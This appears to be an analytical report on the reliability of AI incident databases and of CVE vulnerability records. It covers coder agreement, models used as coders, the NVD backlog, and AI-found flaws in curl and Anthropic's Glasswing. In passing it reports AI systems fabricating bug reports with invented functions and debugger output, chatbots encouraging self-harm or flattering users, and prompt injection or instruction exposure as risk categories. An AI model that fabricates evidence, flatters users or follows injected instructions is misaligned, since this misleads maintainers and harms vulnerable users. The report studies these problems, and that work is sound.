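Searching the free text for words such as "died" is an easy way to find reports of deaths that were given the wrong code. The search also returns irrelevant reports, such as those of a battery that died, so a person still has to read the results.

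### Agreement beyond chance

The narrative usually makes clear whether a patient died. Many other labels are less obvious, so researchers ask two people to code the same records independently and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage of agreement overstates the coders' reliability when one answer is much more common than the rest.

Suppose two coders read 100 AI incidents and decide whether each one harmed somebody.

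| | Second coder: harm | Second coder: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: harm | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First coder: no harm | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 incidents. But each coder says "harm" 80% of the time. If they had answered at random at that rate, both would have said "harm" for 64% of the incidents (0.8 × 0.8) and "no harm" for another 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining 32 points that the coders achieve:

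kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If each coder had said "harm" half the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. The low kappa reflects a real problem with the rarer label. Both coders would report 20 harmless incidents, but only ten of those incidents would be the same.

Coders can reach high kappas when they have few choices and good evidence. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of AI services into four causes, such as infrastructure and model configuration. Two of them first coded about a fifth of the failures separately and rewrote the rules wherever they had disagreed. A later check on 31 failures gave a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). The paper reports raw agreement of about 90%, which is probably rounded, because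 90% agreement across four categories would give a kappa of at most about 0.87. The engineers were also coding failures of a kind they dealt with at work, whereas someone coding the overdose in Leeds would be working from a newspaper article.

### Events that do not belong

Coders first have to decide whether an event is an AI incident at all, and the databases' definitions leave plenty of room for disagreement. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that AIID does not define harm strictly. AIID advises contributors to record harm if there is a "plausible argument" that it occurred. AIAAIC looks for a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

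Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, looked at six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and thought that three might not qualify as incidents, depending on the definition. In the first two, Adobe had used a competitor's images as training data and OpenAI had used YouTube videos. In the third, scientific journals had published papers with AI-written introductions. The sample is too small to give a useful error rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%), and it was filtered for events with global reach. It does show where coders can disagree, since a coder who regards copyright infringement as harm would keep the first two entries. Those two might also qualify under the OECD's current definition, which covers breaches of certain legal rights.

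Composite narratives, like those among AIM's entries on chatbots and self-harm, are a clearer mistake, because they are not single events under anyone's definition.

Researchers can also add unsuitable records when they collect data by keyword. The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten most important risks in software built on large language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared OWASP's expert ranking with 6,639 records. Of these, 342 came from AIAAIC and 6,297 came from three catalogues of software flaws. The catalogue records were included because they mentioned terms such as "AI" or "machine learning".

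More than a third of the records (2,394) fitted none of the 20 risk categories. Lambros and Wilson describe these as real AI harms, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate, but most of them cannot be, because AIAAIC supplied only 342 records. At least 2,052 must come from the catalogues of software flaws, and these are probably valid records of flaws that have little to do with language models.

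### Uncertain harms and vague causes

Deciding what harm an incident caused is often harder than deciding whether to include it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed AIID's main harm taxonomy partly to reduce differences between annotators. Paeth and colleagues report that repeated work on the definitions, examples and procedures reduced those differences but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators draw on their own cultural and personal experience. They do not report a kappa. Under the taxonomy, annotators can record a tangible harm only if there was an observable injury, loss or damage. For intangible harms, such as a violation of someone's rights, it may be impossible to say whether the harm happened or only could have.

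A firm rule can make coders agree without making the answer any more certain. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 incidents and assumed the worst whenever it was unclear whether harm had occurred. In one incident, a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down. Nobody knows whether that was the wrong decision, but the coders treated it as wrong and recorded significant harm to the user. A team with the opposite rule would have recorded none, and the coders within each team could have agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1.

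Li and colleagues had two people code the incidents separately, after training on a tenth of them, and then discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. This should catch slips that a lone coder would miss. But the finished dataset contains only the agreed labels, so a later user cannot tell which ones the coders initially disagreed on. Publishing both original sets of labels would solve this with almost no extra work.

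Causes are even vaguer. Li and colleagues use 14 types of failure, including hallucination, in which a model invents something, and failure of commonsense reasoning. The Leeds pharmacy chatbot's advice could fit either label. In AIID's taxonomy of technical failures, annotators save the passage they relied on and their reasons along with the label, so a second person can check their reasoning.

Categories of victims overlap too. Richards and colleagues had to create their own categories for AIID's 962 incidents because the database listed harmed parties individually, such as The Guardian or one victim's family. They separated "users" of a system from "participants", such as job applicants who find they are being assessed by software, but another researcher might call those applicants users.

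That choice may affect a finding that Li and colleagues emphasise. Most of their incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the AI system, whereas an earlier analysis of 639 incidents found that the great majority harmed the person using it. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative AI and older systems. This is plausible, since the victim of a deepfake may never have used the software that made it, but some of the contrast could come from different definitions of a user.

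Two studies of responses to AI incidents show how much a statistic can depend on definitions. AIID's editors began tagging official responses in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found one for only 5.8% of new incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) found responses in 1,136 of 1,200 AIID records, or 95%. AIID's tag is for a public acknowledgement by the developer or the organisation that used the system, while Popchanovska and colleagues also counted lawsuits, regulators' investigations and any other action that an article described.

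### Language models as coders

Coding thousands of incidents by hand takes months, so researchers increasingly give the job to language models. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4 Turbo on 1,060 AIAAIC incidents. The model had to identify the actions people took to repair the harm and the people and organisations involved. On a sample of 200 incidents, its accuracy was 87% for actions and 79% for those involved, both lower than the agreement among the three human coders.

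Accuracy figures like these are not corrected for chance. If a type of action occurs in one in ten incidents, a model that never reports it will be right 90% of the time.

Later comparisons used kappa, and the models did better. Popchanovska and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read one article for each of 9,705 entries in AIID, AIAAIC and AIM and list the responses it described. The model then gave each list up to five of 32 labels. Two people labelled 300 of the lists without seeing the model's labels or each other's. Mengesha and colleagues tested how well Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small older model, could identify AIID incidents in which self-driving cars caused injury or damage, and incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

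| Study | Task | Human coders | Agreement between humans | Agreement between model and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Comes After Harm?* | Actions to repair harm | 3 | 93% | 87% accuracy |
| *What Comes After Harm?* | People and organisations involved | 3 | 90% | 79% accuracy |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Self-driving cars | 3 | Kappa 0.56 | Kappa 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Chatbots and self-harm | 4 | Kappa 0.68 | Kappa 0.81 |
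| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses to incidents | 2 | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.84 and 0.88 |

In the last three rows, the model agreed with people better than they agreed with one another. We would expect this pattern if the models made fewer errors than the people did. For example, suppose two people each get 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong, independently, while a model gets none wrong. The model agrees with each person 90% of the time, but the two people agree with each other only 82% of the time (both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time).

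Other explanations are possible. The two people in Popchanovska and colleagues' study saw only the model's summaries of the articles, so they couldn't catch a response that the model had missed. Mengesha and colleagues had very few raters, and one rater's perfect agreement with the model made them suspect that the answers had leaked. They call the exercise a sanity check, which seems right.

Agreement can also be good overall but poor on one part of a task. For self-driving cars, kappa on whether the relevant kind of harm had occurred was only 0.51 between the model and people, compared with 0.80 between people. In the study of responses, kappa for a label about conflicts of interest was 0.17 between the two people and 0.21 between the model and one of them. The two people chose exactly the same set of labels for only 27% of the records. The model's set was identical to one person's for 48%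 of the records and to the other's for 55%.

Popchanovska and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles. It judged 87% of them faithful. Most of the others omitted a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim. Such omissions are a serious problem in AI incident data because so many incidents rest on allegations. For example, a lawyer's claim that a company had ignored warnings might be recorded as a fact.

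The errors were concentrated in articles that weren't in English, so many of the affected articles will be about countries that the databases already cover poorly. The concentration also means that fewer articles are affected than if the errors were spread at random. The articles with any responses had about five statements each, so a random spread would have put at least one error in about half of them.

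Researchers can fix a model's instructions if they check it before using it on the full dataset. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), researchers used a model to identify which of 171 work tasks were involved in each of 286 incidents. On a trial sample, its agreement with people was at a level often described as substantial, but fell short of the standard the researchers had set. They changed the prompt so that an incident had to match the industry as well as the task. Better instructions could not help with incidents that involved none of the listed tasks, so the researchers dropped those, about a quarter of the total, leaving 214.

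### Why rare labels are often wrong

Lambros and Wilson measured precision separately for each category, which few other studies of AI incidents have done. They labeled each record by a vote of three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3), all much weaker than today's best. Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. It was 31% for the exposure of a system's hidden instructions, partly because attackers often expose those instructions to write a better injection. For weaknesses in the databases that AI systems use to search text by meaning, precision was 13%, so the label was wrong for about seven of every eight records that received it.

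A model can have precision that low while rarely making mistakes. If only 20 of the 6,639 records truly concerned those search databases, a model could find all of them and wrongly apply the label to just 2% of the rest. That would add about 132 false records, so the label's precision would be 20 ÷ 152, or 13%. Coders therefore have to be more careful with rarer kinds of incident, which are often the ones people search a database for.

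If researchers know both precision and recall, they can correct a count:

estimated true number = number labelled × precision ÷ recall

With 152 labels, a precision of 13% and a recall of 100%, the estimate is 20. If the model had found only half of the real cases, it would be 40. (Lambros and Wilson write that low precision calls for a large upward correction, which is backwards. Low precision lowers the estimate, and low recall raises it.)

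The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of precision and recall. Lambros and Wilson checked 323 labels by hand specifically for precision, all from the catalogues of software flaws. They had no measure of precision for the AIAAIC records, and no measure of recall either for 16 of the 20 categories. They assumed a recall of roughly 1%, which multiplies a count by about 100 and could easily affect a category's rank more than the incidents do. Misinformation came second in their incident-based ranking but 13th in the experts' ranking, and its high place depends on the AIAAIC records.

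The paper also contradicts itself about whether the models ever marked a record as outside all the categories. It first says that they could, and that they did so for 2,394 records. Later it says that the classifier never gave that answer, although about 38% of the 1,200 records that a person had checked belonged outside the categories. If the later statement is correct, the models wrongly put hundreds of records from the checked sample alone into categories. A newer test that allowed the answer identified only about half of the records that belonged outside.

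Even so, ranking the categories by frequency gave an order close to the one from the person's labels, with a rank correlation of 0.918, where 1 means the same order. Common categories still rank above rare ones even when many individual labels are wrong. The person labeled each record before seeing the models' votes but made the final decision after seeing them, which may have brought the two sets of labels closer together. On 46 separately collected incidents involving AI agents, the models reproduced only 26% of the existing labels.

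### Looking for harm to workers

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) tried to determine how AI harms people at work, using AIM and AIID data from August 2024.

AIM's label for incidents that affected workers returned 600 incidents in the United States since January 2023, with 6,744 news reports. But AIM had marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% in the database as a whole, so about 210 had not yet harmed anyone. The label also combined people whose jobs AI had changed or replaced with engineers under pressure to build AI systems, two groups a ministry would want to treat very differently. The OECD has since changed its classification method, so the percentages may no longer hold.

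AIID had no label for workers, so Ledford searched the full text of its news reports for seven keywords. Ledford then read the results and kept the incidents in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace.

| Keyword | Incidents found | Related to labour | Precision | Share of all 57 labour incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 6 | 6 | 100% | 11% |
| Workplace | 37 | 22 | 59% | 39% |
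| Firing | 19 | 11 | 58% | 19% |
| Unemployment | 8 | 4 | 50% | 7% |
| Hiring | 44 | 21 | 48% | 37% |
| Worker death | 17 | 8 | 47% | 14% |
| Compensation | 33 | 11 | 33% | 19% |
| All seven, without repeats | 127 | 57 | 45% | 100% |

The keyword "scheduling" returned only relevant stories, all about software that manages shifts, but it missed 51 of the 57 incidents. "Compensation" also returned stories about settlements with consumers. The last row shows 100% because Ledford saw only incidents whose reports contained at least one of the seven keywords. Nobody knows how many incidents this excluded.

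How the news frames an incident also affects the results. Often only some of the reports attached to an AIID incident treat it as a labour story. Different articles described Amazon's recruiting tool, which ranked women lower than men, as a problem of biased data or as an example of algorithms that could outperform human judgment. Whether a keyword search finds such an incident can depend on which articles a contributor submitted.

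The labour incident totals for AIM and AIID are not directly comparable. AIM's 600 incidents covered one country over 19 months and included threats, while AIID's 57 came from the whole database and excluded threats. Ledford concluded that neither database described the risks to workers well enough to support policy.

### One taxonomy or several

A standard label for workers, with a written definition, would have made Ledford's job much easier. Agarwal and Nene want standard taxonomies of AI incidents and harms, with categories for severity and cause. They found that AIID and AIAAIC shared only six basic fields. The 42 professionals Mengesha and colleagues interviewed also had no shared way of describing incidents. Experience in drug safety strongly supports a standard, since VigiBase could hardly pool reports from so many countries if each used its own names for reactions.

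But even with MedDRA, two coders can choose different terms for the same reaction, so analysts need grouped searches to find all the related cases. The harms that people attribute to AI also keep changing, whereas a swollen lip means the same thing today as it did thirty years ago. Li and colleagues started from two published taxonomies of harm and had to rebuild the privacy category and add a harm that neither contained. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine labels to the 23 in a taxonomy that other researchers had drawn from published frameworks, and the new labels made up 37–42% of all those assigned in each database. Some of the new labels overlap with the old ones, so the older taxonomy could have classified some of those incidents, but it had no separate label for lawsuits or for companies that denied responsibility.

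AIID instead lets different groups add taxonomies to the same incidents, such as CSET's taxonomy of harms and another of technical failures. MIT's AI Incident Tracker also applies its own risk and severity labels to these incidents. This suits a varied collection because annotators can leave an incident out of one taxonomy without affecting its labels in another. For example, a taxonomy of technical failures is of little use for a fraud in which the criminals' voice-cloning software worked as intended, but the incident can still have harm labels.

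Each taxonomy covers only a minority of the incidents, so an analysis of which failures cause which harms can use only the incidents labeled for both. Analysts also cannot always convert one taxonomy into another. If one taxonomy separates injured users from injured bystanders and another has only "physical injury", analysts can merge the two narrower categories, but they cannot split the broader one without rereading the incidents.

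Mengesha and colleagues don't use a fixed taxonomy. In their method, the analyst writes down who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which events count and over what period, and the incident records are then searched for matches. This is more flexible than relying on a label that somebody chose years earlier for another purpose. But each new question requires a new round of coding, and two analysts who word the same question differently may get different counts.

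The case for a single standard seems strongest for facts that almost every user needs, such as the date of the event, the product, the country and whether the harm is alleged or confirmed. For causes and types of harm, several taxonomies over the same records seem better for now, provided that each has a codebook and a measured kappa for every label. The databases would also need to record who or what assigned each label, including the version of any language model, so that users can distinguish real changes from those caused by a change of coder.

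Agarwal and Nene also recommend regular audits for misclassified entries, which would be useful however many taxonomies are in use. The audit samples need to be fairly large. The engineers who recoded 31 failures had clear categories and agreed on nearly all of them, but with so few failures, their kappa could have been as low as 0.75.

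## Errors in vulnerability records and the flood of machine-found flaws

Experts disagree about how serious a software flaw is, which versions of the software contain it and whether it threatens security at all, even though flaws should be easier to classify than AI incidents. Anyone with a copy of the code can examine a flaw, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has given each reported flaw one number since 1999. In 2026 AI systems became so good at finding flaws that the number of records doubled, and neither the people who complete the records nor those who repair the software have kept up.

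### How a CVE record is made

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed web address crashes curl, a free program that transfers data and runs on tens of billions of devices. Curl's creator describes what happens next in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). The seven maintainers on the security team check the claim. They dismiss most reports and move ordinary bugs to a public list. If the flaw is a vulnerability, they and the researcher agree on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and write a patch. The project then publishes the flaw under a CVE number.

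Only a CVE Numbering Authority can assign a CVE number. Many authorities are companies or projects, such as curl, that number the flaws in their own software. Security firms and government agencies can also qualify, and MITRE, which runs the programme, covers software that no other authority does. An authority can mark a record as disputed if a developer believes the supposed flaw is harmless, and can reject a record that turns out to be a duplicate or not a vulnerability. Rejected numbers stay in the catalogue to prevent reuse, so an analyst who counts numbers instead of valid records will overcount vulnerabilities.

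The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies every record, and its staff "enrich" some of them by adding a severity score from 0 to 10, a standard code for the type of weakness, and a machine-readable list of affected products and versions. Many organisations use software that compares this list with the programs they have installed. If a version is missing from the list, organisations running it may never learn that they need a patch.

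### Scores, versions and names

The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A scorer answers questions such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether the attacker needs a password, and a formula turns the answers into a number. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users, who answered some of the questions differently even for common types of flaw. When 59 of them scored the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings from the first time. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from individual scorers being inconsistent, so choosing better scorers would not remove it. Curl's maintainers use only their four levels because, as Stenberg puts it, they "basically don't believe in CVSS scoring".

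Lists of affected versions are often wrong too. *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) used a program to compare the versions mentioned in the summaries and linked reports for 78,296 CVE numbers with the NVD's lists. Only 60% matched exactly. Some of the NVD's lists had too many versions and others too few. The program had a precision of 94% and a recall of 99%, so its own errors can't have caused most of the mismatches.

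In *Cleaning the NVD*, Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues (2020) also found inconsistent company and product names. As with brand names in drug reports, a search for one name misses flaws filed under another.

One flaw can also have two CVE numbers. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists 95 CVE numbers for 91 findings by its AI models, because four of the findings have two numbers each. The title of one of the four, in the FreeBSD operating system, mentions two faults, so two numbers may be correct. The titles of the other three each describe a single fault. This is a small sample from an unusual source, but it suggests that duplicates survive even when one organisation tracks all its own findings.

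### The enrichment backlog

The NVD fell behind in early 2024 and has not caught up. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). NIST staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. At that pace, they could have enriched only about 37% of the records published in 2026 by mid-November.

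On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record in the NVD. It now gives priority to three categories of flaw, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). These include flaws in critical software and those in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains this catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used. Other records still appear in the NVD, but with no date for enrichment. NIST also moved the whole backlog from before March 2026 into this unscheduled group, though users can email to ask for a particular record to be enriched.

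Two smaller changes affect the quality of the records that NIST still enriches. NIST used to give every flaw its own severity score, even if the numbering authority had already supplied one. It no longer does so routinely, which saves work but removes a second opinion. The database will look more consistent with one score for each flaw, even though scoring hasn't improved. NIST also used to reanalyse every enriched record that later changed. It now does so only if it knows that the change matters, so a company's correction to a list of versions may not reach the NVD's copy.

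Giving priority to exploited flaws works only if CISA's catalogue includes them. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes a case in which it did not. OpenEMR is free medical records software that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. VulnCheck, the security firm where Baines works, put decoy copies of the software online in seven countries. Five flaws received CVE numbers on 8 November, and attackers began exploiting them within 24 hours. By 4 December the firm had seen attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws, but CISA's catalogue contained none of them.

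VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws and had issued many of these CVE numbers itself, so it benefits from showing that the official list is slow. The attacks also came from only 12 internet addresses. But a hospital running the software would have wanted to know about the attacks, and they would not have moved the flaws up the queue under NIST's rules.

### A hundred thousand records

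VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 on the afternoon of 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. Both counts were more than double the 48,150 recorded for all of 2025, with six weeks of the year left.

VulnCheck's own figures are hard to reconcile. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a post dated 9 November, gives a total of 93,450 for the year. Reaching 100,222 four days later would take about 1,700 new records a day. The tracking site Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 for the first eight months, which implies an average of about 530 a day from then until mid-November. The figure in the post was therefore probably about two weeks old, or VulnCheck counted differently.

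A researcher at VulnCheck attributes most of the rise in disclosures to people searching for flaws with AI. The monthly figures fit this explanation: Google's security researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Some of the longer-term growth came from the CVE Program allowing more organisations to issue CVE numbers. A single project can also add many records at once, as OpenEMR did with more than 100 in November.

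VulnCheck says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. If so, the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the total. But that percentage is hard to reproduce from the published counts.

| Source | Flaws counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, 2025 | Added to its list of exploited flaws, whatever their age | 884 |
| VulnCheck, 2025 | The same, with 2025 CVE numbers only | About 422 |
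| Google, January–August 2026 | Disclosed and exploited in those months | 141 |
| Zero Day Clock, January–August 2026 | First listed as exploited in any of four catalogues, whatever their age | 674 |
| Calculated from VulnCheck's share, to 13 November 2026 | 1.4% of 100,222 | About 1,400 |

The 2025 figures come from VulnCheck's announcement on Business Wire. Dividing them by that year's 48,150 records gives 1.8% with older flaws and 0.9% without them. Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026) rounded the lower figure to 1%. For 2026, Zero Day Clock combines four catalogues, including VulnCheck's own, so a total of 1,400 by mid-November would have required exploitation to accelerate sharply in the autumn. The 1.4% figure more likely covers a different period or set of flaws.

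It is reasonable to say that about one published flaw in a hundred is exploited, but that doesn't mean the danger has stayed the same. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, already more than the 127 it counted in all of 2025, and the monthly rate rose by two-thirds. Attackers have also had less time to exploit recent flaws. Zero Day Clock doesn't divide exploited flaws by published records, because a change in who may issue CVE numbers affects the number of published records but not the number of exploited flaws.

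### Invented bugs, then trivial ones

Most free software projects have few maintainers, usually with other work, so a doubling of reports affects them more than it would a large company. The curl project has the best public record of the reports such maintainers receive.

During 2025 the curl project received many reports that AI systems had made up. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, shows one that described a crash in a function that did not exist and included invented output from a debugging tool. Curl had run a bounty programme since 2019 and had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. It closed the programme at the end of January 2026. Stenberg wrote that by then fewer than one report in 20 was real.

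| Period | Volume of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | More than 15% |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week by September | Less than 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One batch from Anthropic, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

Invented reports had almost disappeared by the spring. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's creator says that the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had all involved AI, and that they were usually accurate but far too long.

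This improvement has made more work for maintainers. If the number of reports doubles and the confirmed share triples, they have six times as many vulnerabilities to repair. They can dismiss an invented report once they notice that the function it describes does not exist, but a good report takes hours or days to assess. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest. In October, about ten reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026, and one release that month fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

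One batch of the newer reports came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches free software for flaws. At the curl project's request, it examined curl's code and reported 45 vulnerabilities, rating one as medium and 44 as low. Stenberg (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
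| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner was good at finding mistakes but poor at judging whether they mattered. Of its 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only five (11%) correctly identified a vulnerability. Users had never encountered many of the bugs. The report that was completely wrong described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

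The 11% does not show that quality has fallen since the spring. With only 45 reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 24%. The curl project had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have received CVE numbers a year earlier. Decisions about whether a bug is a vulnerability can also change within days. VulnCheck counted six confirmed vulnerabilities when the maintainers had published 34 of the reports, but only five remained once the maintainers had assessed all 45.

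### What Anthropic's ledger counts

Anthropic has been looking for flaws in free software on a much larger scale, mainly under a programme called Project Glasswing. It publishes a ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. At first, the ledger shows only a hash of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the details, so that attackers can't use those details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that they haven't changed.

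VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted 7,349 entries in the ledger as of 2 November. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 217 were marked as fixed, another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers and 193 had not yet been sent. The rest were 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. VulnCheck concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers with unimpressive findings.

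Anthropic's dashboard for the same date gives a different number of repairs.

| Anthropic's figures, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that its models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The number of reports matches VulnCheck's count almost exactly (217 + 4,866 = 5,083), so the disagreement is about the fixes. The ledger may lag behind because Anthropic adds most details only when a flaw's disclosure period ends. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports a similar gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202 fixes. Over the following two months, maintainers fixed 15 more flaws according to the ledger, or 208 more according to the dashboard. The dashboard's figure seems closer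 to the truth, although neither figure shows that Anthropic's reports prompted the fixes. VulnCheck found several patches that were older than the reports, probably because someone else had discovered the flaw first.

VulnCheck also misread the duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, but Garrity took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. An entry for a flaw that was already known counts as withdrawn instead. So does an entry that Anthropic has replaced after editing its details, so the 419 withdrawn findings aren't all mistakes.

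The duplicates still reflect badly on Anthropic. They make up 23% of the ledger, and many had already gone to maintainers. In October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to maintainers who had asked for them. By November, removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings had lowered the count to 3,225.

Anthropic's headline accuracy of 94.2% is also easy to misunderstand. It is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real, including duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms review the most serious findings first, so the figure cannot be applied to the 31,590 they have not reviewed. It also does not contradict curl's 11%, as VulnCheck suggests. Curl's reports had skipped the outside firms, and 91% of those reports described a real problem, which is roughly what the 94.2% measures.

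Most of the evidence therefore points to true reports arriving faster than maintainers can fix the flaws, rather than to false reports. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, 4,458 had no known patch. At the pace of the previous two months, maintainers would need more than three years to fix them all, even if nobody reported any more. Some of these reports are false, since 3,225 were sent unchecked, but the lack of a patch is not evidence that a report is false.

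Anthropic is also shortening the time it waits before publishing a flaw's details, from 90 days to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Unless repairs speed up to match, attackers will be able to read records of more flaws that users cannot yet patch.

VulnCheck linked 442 CVE records, about 0.5% of the year's total, to flaws found by Anthropic, and reported that attackers had so far exploited two of them. At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, the number would have been about six. Chance could explain the difference, and many of the records are recent.

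### Flaws in the models themselves

All of these flaws are in ordinary software, even when an AI system found them. A flaw in an AI model is harder to record because CVE records are designed for products that have versions, give the same result each time they are tested, and contain faulty code that somebody can repair.

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot from Leeds recommends a double dose in 2% of conversations. A researcher cannot prove this with one transcript, because the company may try the same question and get a safe answer. Even after 20 attempts, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The company would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After a repair, 20 safe answers would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because the company would probably have got the same result before it.

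The model may also change before a report is filed. A report about the flattering version of ChatGPT, filed two weeks after its release, would have described a system that OpenAI had already withdrawn. Users often cannot tell which version they were using.

A third difficulty is that models from different companies can share a weakness. Under the CVE rules, products that contain the same faulty code usually share one CVE number, while products whose developers independently made similar mistakes get one each. If the same sentence makes five companies' chatbots ignore their safety rules, it is unclear which case applies, and the database could reasonably count one flaw or five.

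*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI systems. The report has fields for the system version, time and session, which help the developer find the conversation, and a field for how common the flaw is likely to be. The paper also calls for developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, and for a shared centre that would pass a report to every company whose model might have the same weakness. In principle, these ideas address all three difficulties. The paper does not test whether people fill in the form correctly or whether companies repair more flaws as a result.

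The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) handles repeated evidence by separating vulnerabilities from reports. A vulnerability is a general way a system fails, and a report is one documented example of it. Five researchers who test the pharmacy's chatbot can add five reports under one vulnerability. Besides security flaws, AVID accepts failures of ethics and performance, such as a model that completes sentences in a sexist way.

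Nobody seems to have measured what share of known model flaws AVID covers, how many of its entries are duplicates or how often its coders agree. No law requires developers to submit flaws to it, so a model may have no entries because nobody has tested it. AVID's entries are useful as examples, but their number cannot show that one model is safer than another.

Some model flaws may not belong in a security catalogue. McGregor argues that security methods fit other AI incidents badly, and that governments collecting security incidents should label them as security incidents. For example, the CVSS questions used to score severity are about what an attacker can do, but a hiring model that ranks women lower than men causes harm without an attacker. A scorer would have to leave the questions blank or invent answers.

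### Which intake rules helped

The best-supported measure is asking for a reproducible demonstration. All 45 of Anthropic's reports to curl came with material for triggering the problem, and 41 of the problems were real. The invented reports of 2025 would have failed such a test because a function that does not exist cannot be made to crash. But a demonstration doesn't show that a bug threatens anyone, and 36 of the 41 real problems did not qualify as vulnerabilities. No project has published a comparison of similar reports with and without demonstrations, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

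Someone also has to run the code offered as proof of a flaw. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's researchers review public code that is supposed to exploit known flaws. Fake AI-written code was common for flaws that had attracted publicity, but the researchers more often rejected an entry because it contained no exploit code at all.

Curl's decision to stop paying for reports is harder to judge. The share of reports that were confirmed recovered within months, but AI models were improving at the same time, and the project had also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub and then back on 1 March, as Stenberg explains in *curl security moves again* (2026). In April, more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same rise in volume and quality. Not all of them had closed a bounty that winter, so better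 models probably explain much of the recovery.

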